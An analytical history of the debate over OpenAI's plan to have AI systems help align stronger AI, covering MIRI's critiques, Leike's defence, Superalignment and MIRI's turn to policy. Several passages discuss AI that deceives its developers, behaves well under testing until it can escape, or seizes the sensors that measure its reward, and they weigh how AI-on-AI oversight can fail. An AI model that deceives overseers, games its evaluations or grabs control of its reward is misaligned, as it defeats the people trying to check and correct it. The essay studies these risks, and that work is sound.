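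When a reader asked about MIRI's own plan, Bensinger answered that for solving alignment, "we don't currently have one". He said Soares and Yudkowsky were explaining their views to other people and watching for hopeful ideas. MIRI made sure that somebody funded any idea that had "a tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money. He expected MIRI to put everything it had into an idea with a significant amount of hope, as it had with the research programme it gave up on in 2020, but no idea then met that standard. He thought an organisation building AGI needed a plan more urgently than MIRI did, and recommended that such an organisation aim for whichever pivotal act was easiest to align an AI for. This advice alarmed another commenter, who thought that pivotal acts require very good judgment and that people who worked on AI capabilities had shown bad judgment by doing so.

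The critique Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking about appeared only in part. In March 2023, Soares (2023) offered what he called "a fragment of my answer" in *Deep Deceptiveness*. He described an AI whose developers have trained it to abandon any thought that looks like deceiving them. The training doesn't change the fact that deceiving them would help it reach its goals, and a capable enough reasoner may arrive at the same plan by steps nobody trained it to avoid. Soares couldn't find any discussion of this problem in the laboratories' plans. He added that there was much more to say about why alignment is a particularly tricky task to give an AI.

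### The objection that OpenAI had only a plan to find a plan

By then readers had answered the challenge at length. One of them spent about two hours on a list of thirteen points, then deleted one at random as a reminder that no such list is complete. This reader's general complaint was that OpenAI had written "a meta-plan" to build something cleverer and try again, because it didn't know how to solve alignment. OpenAI said that interpretability mattered, but the reader couldn't see where the plan used it. The reader compared this to a proof of a theorem that assumes X, where something is probably wrong if nobody can find the step that would fail without X.

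The same reader worked out what the plan requires each time a model improves. Suppose OpenAI finishes version V, and the alignment team starts using it for research while the rest of the company starts building V+1. The company must either hold back work on V+1 until the alignment team has finished, or assume that V, which is already in use, won't kill everyone before then. The reader saw no procedure for holding anything back.

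Another answer, *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan* (2022), listed six things that all have to happen for the plan to prevent a catastrophe, and graded how well OpenAI and Leike had covered each one:

| Step | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Build an AI that helps with alignment research | Adequate |
| Use it mainly for alignment, and slow capabilities research if necessary | Inadequate |
| Evaluate the alignment strategies it proposes | Unclear |
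| Decide when it is safe to build a more powerful helper | Not addressed |
| Use an aligned AI to end the period of danger | Not addressed |
| Work out what future people want and use AI to reach it | Not addressed |

Covering the last two steps is a lot to ask of a blog post about technical research. Omitting the second and fourth is harder to excuse, because the research itself depends on them. In the response's example, a well-meaning researcher has an AI helper that has doubled the pace of alignment research. A slightly larger model might make it ten times as fast, every model so far has been safe, and the current helper finds no major problems. So the researcher builds the larger one, and can repeat this reasoning until a model turns out to be dangerous.

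A further objection was about evidence. Developers choose between models by looking at their behaviour, and an unaligned AI that understands its situation will behave well until it can escape. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after a test = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | unaligned)

If both kinds of AI always pass, the fraction is 1 and passing is no evidence of alignment, however often developers repeat the test. If an unaligned AI instead fails half the time, each pass doubles the odds that an AI is aligned. An AI with a 10 percent chance of being aligned would then have a 78 percent chance after passing five independent tests. So the plan depends on AI helpers that are good at research but still bad at hiding misalignment. A commenter who had talked to people working on language models guessed that OpenAI expected a few years of models with a graduate student's research skills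 and almost no ability to deceive. Models have since deceived people, but researchers have caught many of them, so the fraction was still below 1 for those models.

### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, answered the challenge with links to three of his earlier posts. The best known, *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), compares using one AI to control another with asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Tokyo. He argues that such plans are brittle because something unexpected always goes wrong, and people can't recover if they were relying on the AI to notice problems they couldn't see themselves. If one AI designs another and makes a mistake, people have no better way to test the second for misalignment, because they would already have used a better test on the first if they had one. The mayor of Tokyo should therefore reject the plan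 even if he can't say exactly how it will fail.

Wentworth had taken the image from a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens, who mocked the idea of using unreliable software to correct unreliable hardware. Several readers pointed out that engineers routinely do this. One worked for a company that had sold billions of dollars' worth of products that detect and repair their own errors. Wentworth replied that error-correcting codes rest on a very well understood theory of information, and that he would be far more optimistic about AI overseeing AI if alignment had a theory that solid.

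The reader also suggested limiting the weaker AI to switching off the stronger one, so that it couldn't do any damage itself. Wentworth answered that it would need excellent interpretability tools to know when to act, and that people who had such tools probably wouldn't need the weaker AI.

Another reader thought Wentworth had started the story in the wrong place. In this reader's view, a sensible plan begins with a Tokyo policeman, who trains a slightly stronger policeman, who trains another. At some point, one of them may report that the next would be a Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to avoid it. Wentworth imagined a chain of a hundred creatures from the policeman to Godzilla, and thought something was certain to go wrong. The reader told him to imagine many interlinked chains instead, so that one bad link wouldn't matter.

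Either can be right, depending on whether the failures are independent. If a chain has a hundred links that each hold 99 percent of the time, the whole chain holds 37 percent of the time. If each link has three creatures that fail independently, and breaks only when all three fail, the chain holds 99.99 percent of the time. But if all three fail for the same reason, the chain again holds 37 percent of the time. Wentworth expected AI overseers to fail together, for instance when a new model starts to think in a way that none of them has encountered before.

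His argument doesn't apply to every use of AI. He told a critic who asked about AI research assistants that using them had problems but was "basically not a Godzilla plan", because a person remains in the loop. Eli, a reader who recorded a conversation with him in *Utilizing AI for alignment*, noted that alignment researchers already relied on a language model whenever they used Google. OpenAI's plan starts with AI research assistants and ends with people handing over almost all the research, so the Godzilla comparison fits its later stages better.

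### Leike's reasons for optimism

Leike thanked the critics and, four days after the challenge, published a defence, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He argued first that AI had developed in a lucky direction. A few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents that learned by playing games against one another. Such agents would have cared about winning or surviving, and developers would have had to teach them about human society from scratch. Language models already knew a great deal about what people want, and developers had found it surprisingly easy to train them to behave better.

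He also stressed that the goal was modest, since OpenAI only had to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than people could. He thought that OpenAI could measure its progress and try again, and that people could check research more easily than produce it. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a new system was aligned enough, and acknowledged that aligning systems smarter than people would look very different from current work.

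Mowshowitz thought Leike's evidence about checking was weak. Leike had compared the time it takes to review a paper with the time it takes to write one, and had cited a figure that reviewers agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept a paper. If two reviewers make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 23 percent then implies that each reviewer is wrong about 13 percent of the time, on a simple yes-or-no question about work by people who mostly aren't trying to fool them.

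Yudkowsky claimed that a useful helper must be a dangerous planner, but Leike answered that much weaker systems can help. He gave the example of an AI that proves theorems, since a simple program can check every proof. In *Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, the LessWrong discussion of his post, a commenter distinguished doing alignment research from assisting with it. Google Docs assists with it and is harmless, but using AI to make researchers only 20 percent more productive would not count as a plan to solve alignment. Leike granted that the question was how much planning ability an AI needs to do 95 or 99 percent of the work. He thought a lot might depend on training, since an AI rewarded for each theorem separately has no reason to care what happens after the proof.

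Leike was less confident about philosophy. Another commenter worried that people would accept bad philosophical arguments from an AI, or that AI would match people at everything except philosophy. Leike agreed that checking philosophy may not be easier than doing it, and that a charismatic manifesto written by an AI could be hard to refute. But he doubted that preventing the worst outcomes would require solving many new philosophical problems.

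### The risk of helping capabilities more

Jeffrey Ladish made the most practical objection in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, arguing that an AI able to help alignment researchers would help everyone else at OpenAI too. He wrote "AI research assistant" instead of "alignment research assistant" because he doubted that anyone could build the second without the first. He thought unaligned AGI was much easier to build than aligned AGI, so general help with AI research would tend to produce the unaligned kind sooner. He also cited Soares's point that some alignment work may be hard to speed up in calendar time, however many researchers there are.

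The response with the six steps estimated that OpenAI had about 100 people working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. If an AI assistant triples everyone's output, the company does the work of 300 people on capabilities and 90 on alignment. Alignment work then goes three times as fast, but the next dangerous model arrives in a third of the time.

Leike answered that other researchers would automate their work as soon as they could, so OpenAI's alignment team wouldn't change the overall pace much. He thought some tasks would help alignment more than capabilities, especially those that clarify alignment's basic concepts. He added that a company with automated researchers could turn computing power directly into alignment research instead of having to find more qualified people. He also argued that computing power had driven AI progress more than ideas had. The computation that developers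 used had doubled about every 3.4 months, while efficiency took 16 months to double, and at those rates computation grows 26-fold each time efficiency doubles.

Leike gave the last argument little weight. METR's 2026 estimate of progress at Anthropic suggests that he was right to be cautious, because METR attributed most of a rough doubling in pace to AI help with research. Ladish found the first answer confusing because, even if research assistants were coming anyway, Leike hadn't explained why that made the situation acceptable. Ladish agreed that people should use them for alignment if they were coming anyway, but he didn't think this should be the main plan.

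In an earlier LessWrong discussion of Leike's idea, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter gave a useful test for it. Safe helpers would have to exist before anyone builds a model that they can't make safe. They would also need enough time, or enough speed, to achieve at least about as much as people had achieved in the field until then. Neither Leike nor his critics had much evidence about how much time the helpers would have.

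### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI gave the plan a team, a deadline and a budget. Leike led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. They wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence. Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that they hoped to finish by mid-2027. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

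OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured as of 2023, spread over four years. Leike thought this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. But if OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, the same amount would be only 1.25 percent of the company's total after four years.

The team planned to train its researcher with AI help and search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its tests caught them. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised the commitment and the admission that current methods would not scale to superintelligence, but he remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the approach. If A aligns B and B aligns C, he expected errors to build up as in a game of telephone. He also argued that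 deliberately misaligned models only test for failures someone has thought of. A commenter replied that a misaligned AI of human ability wouldn't lie about everything and would find it hard to coordinate its lies across many copies, so people could still get a lot of useful work out of it.

Yudkowsky asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing or going too slowly. Leike said the team would measure progress on each part of its research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and watch how fast the technology developed. Mowshowitz thought using GPT-5 as a measure was a serious mistake. The team existed because methods that work on current models may fail on much stronger ones, so a well-behaved GPT-5 would be little reassurance.

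Another commenter raised MIRI's older worry that alignment research is a more dangerous job for an AI than engineering, because of what the AI has to think about. The reply's author argued that an AI may have to be vastly superhuman to design the technology for a pivotal act, but only about as good as people to overtake all the alignment research done so far, and guessed that this difference mattered more than keeping the AI ignorant of certain subjects. This is a better answer to Yudkowsky's ranking than the one Ngo gave in 2021, though it assumes that alignment doesn't also need superhuman ability.

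Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, said people have to solve alignment before they build human-level AI because they won't be able to control it otherwise. Leike answered that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a human-level AI aligned enough to help is much easier than solving the problem for good. Leahy called this a sensible point, then asked how OpenAI would make sure its AI was human-level and no more.

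Christiano largely agreed with Leike but identified a trade-off. Developers can judge an AI's proposed actions before it carries them out, but then they lose some of the benefit of an AI that knows more than they do. They can instead let it act and reward good results, but the AI may discover that the surest way to a high reward is to seize control of the sensors or computers that measure those results. He thought neither problem was serious yet, and that people could plausibly get "huge amounts of research" from AI before takeover became a significant risk. After that, he thought, they would need new ideas or good luck.

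Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their ten-month-old team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the 20 percent it promised.

This is weak evidence about whether an AI can do alignment research, because the team ended long before it could have built one. But it supports the critics who asked what would make OpenAI put alignment first when it had other uses for its computers. OpenAI had made an unusually specific public promise and faced no penalty for abandoning it.

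### The laboratories' plans after 2024

Leike took the plan to Anthropic, where his team studied how to align an automated alignment researcher. He later argued that alignment wasn't solved but increasingly looked solvable. According to the *Jan Leike* page of the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, an index to Scott Alexander's popular blog, Leike's idea was to wait until developers were really confident in existing AIs, then use an AI slightly short of superintelligence to do thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months. Alexander agreed that this was the best hope.

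The 2022 response with the six steps put the number of full-time alignment researchers in the world at about 300. They would need almost 17 years to do 5,000 researcher-years of work. An AI workforce that did it in three months would be equivalent to 20,000 people. But Soares's point about calendar time applies here too. Some research can't start until other research has finished, so this workforce might not get 17 years' worth of results.

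OpenAI kept the goal of an automated researcher but described it more broadly. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These targets are for AI research in general, so Ladish's objection applies to them even more than to the 2022 plan. Google DeepMind's approach to AGI safety, published in April 2025, relies on "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge what other AIs do, as in the second stage of OpenAI's plan. DeepMind's approach also includes monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if a model is misaligned anyway, so it depends less on the helper AIs being aligned.

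None of the three companies has given up on AI-assisted alignment. Anthropic's agents already do some of the work that people can check. Carlsmith, who built on Leike's idea before joining Anthropic, thought people could do a lot to improve the odds of success, though he also found failure "unfortunately plausible".

### MIRI's turn to policy

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky had doubted that delay would help and thought the main problem was technical. But in March 2023 he wrote in Time that a six-month pause was too little and that governments should shut down large AI training runs worldwide. MIRI's 2024 strategy put policy first, public communication second and research third. Bourgon, who had become its chief executive, explained that MIRI now considered alignment research extremely unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people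 until humanity understood the subject far better. The agent foundations team left that year to continue its work independently.

MIRI had concluded that politics was less hopeless than research, though it still wasn't optimistic about politics. The public reaction to ChatGPT had shown that people outside the field would listen. Yudkowsky wanted people to use the time from a halt to become more intelligent before resuming AI development. Such a halt is meant to give human researchers more time, not to provide a few more years for AI helpers.

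Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes a fuller answer to OpenAI's plan than MIRI had given in 2023. They accept that fairly weak AIs might help with interpretability, but repeat the objections from 2021 and 2022 that this wouldn't be enough and that people couldn't trust or check an AI able to solve alignment. Their recommendation had changed, and they now called for an international treaty. The book suggests making it illegal to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

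In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft of such an agreement. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and restricts research that could get around the limits. MIRI entered 2026 with an agreement of this kind as its main demand, and raised money to continue its work on policy and communication.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause but made a much smaller proposal in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

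The wait would supply part of what OpenAI's critics found missing from its plan in 2022, a rule for when work on V+1 may use V. But it is too short to advance alignment research much. If AI helpers double the pace of research, 90 days would yield six months of ordinary work. Even 25 times the normal pace would yield the equivalent of only about six years, and Yudkowsky had spoken of fifty years. So the wait makes most sense as time for testing a model. MIRI thinks people don't know how to test such a model well enough to rely on the results, and would not let anyone build it.

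### What the pessimism changed

The clearest effect was on MIRI itself. Its leaders lost hope in their own research in 2020, found nothing to replace it, and by 2024 had turned the organisation into one that mainly tries to persuade governments and the public. MIRI described each step in its own statements. It gave other reasons too, such as the public's new interest in AI, but its low estimate of what research could achieve appears in all the statements.

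The December 2022 challenge also produced new criticism. Some of the best objections came from people outside MIRI, though several of them credited MIRI with many of their ideas. The thirteen-point response includes a note on which points its author had probably absorbed from MIRI. The readers therefore only partly succeeded in making MIRI unnecessary.

Any effect on the laboratories is harder to show. *Deep Deceptiveness* mentions plans by DeepMind's alignment team and by Anthropic, both published in March 2023, about three months after MIRI had asked for them. MIRI's challenge may have encouraged the companies to publish, but they had other reasons to explain themselves that spring, when ChatGPT had made AI a subject of public debate. Early that year, Altman showed Soares a draft of an OpenAI statement on AGI. Soares thought Altman had cut and reworded some passages to allow for more views,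 sometimes including Soares's own, but had not changed his mind about their important disagreements.

MIRI's arguments may have made people at the laboratories more cautious, but all three companies still pursued the approach MIRI had rejected. The arguments may also have made some researchers more eager to pursue it, because someone who believes that alignment is too hard for people, but doesn't share Yudkowsky's view of AI helpers, has a good reason to want those helpers as soon as possible.
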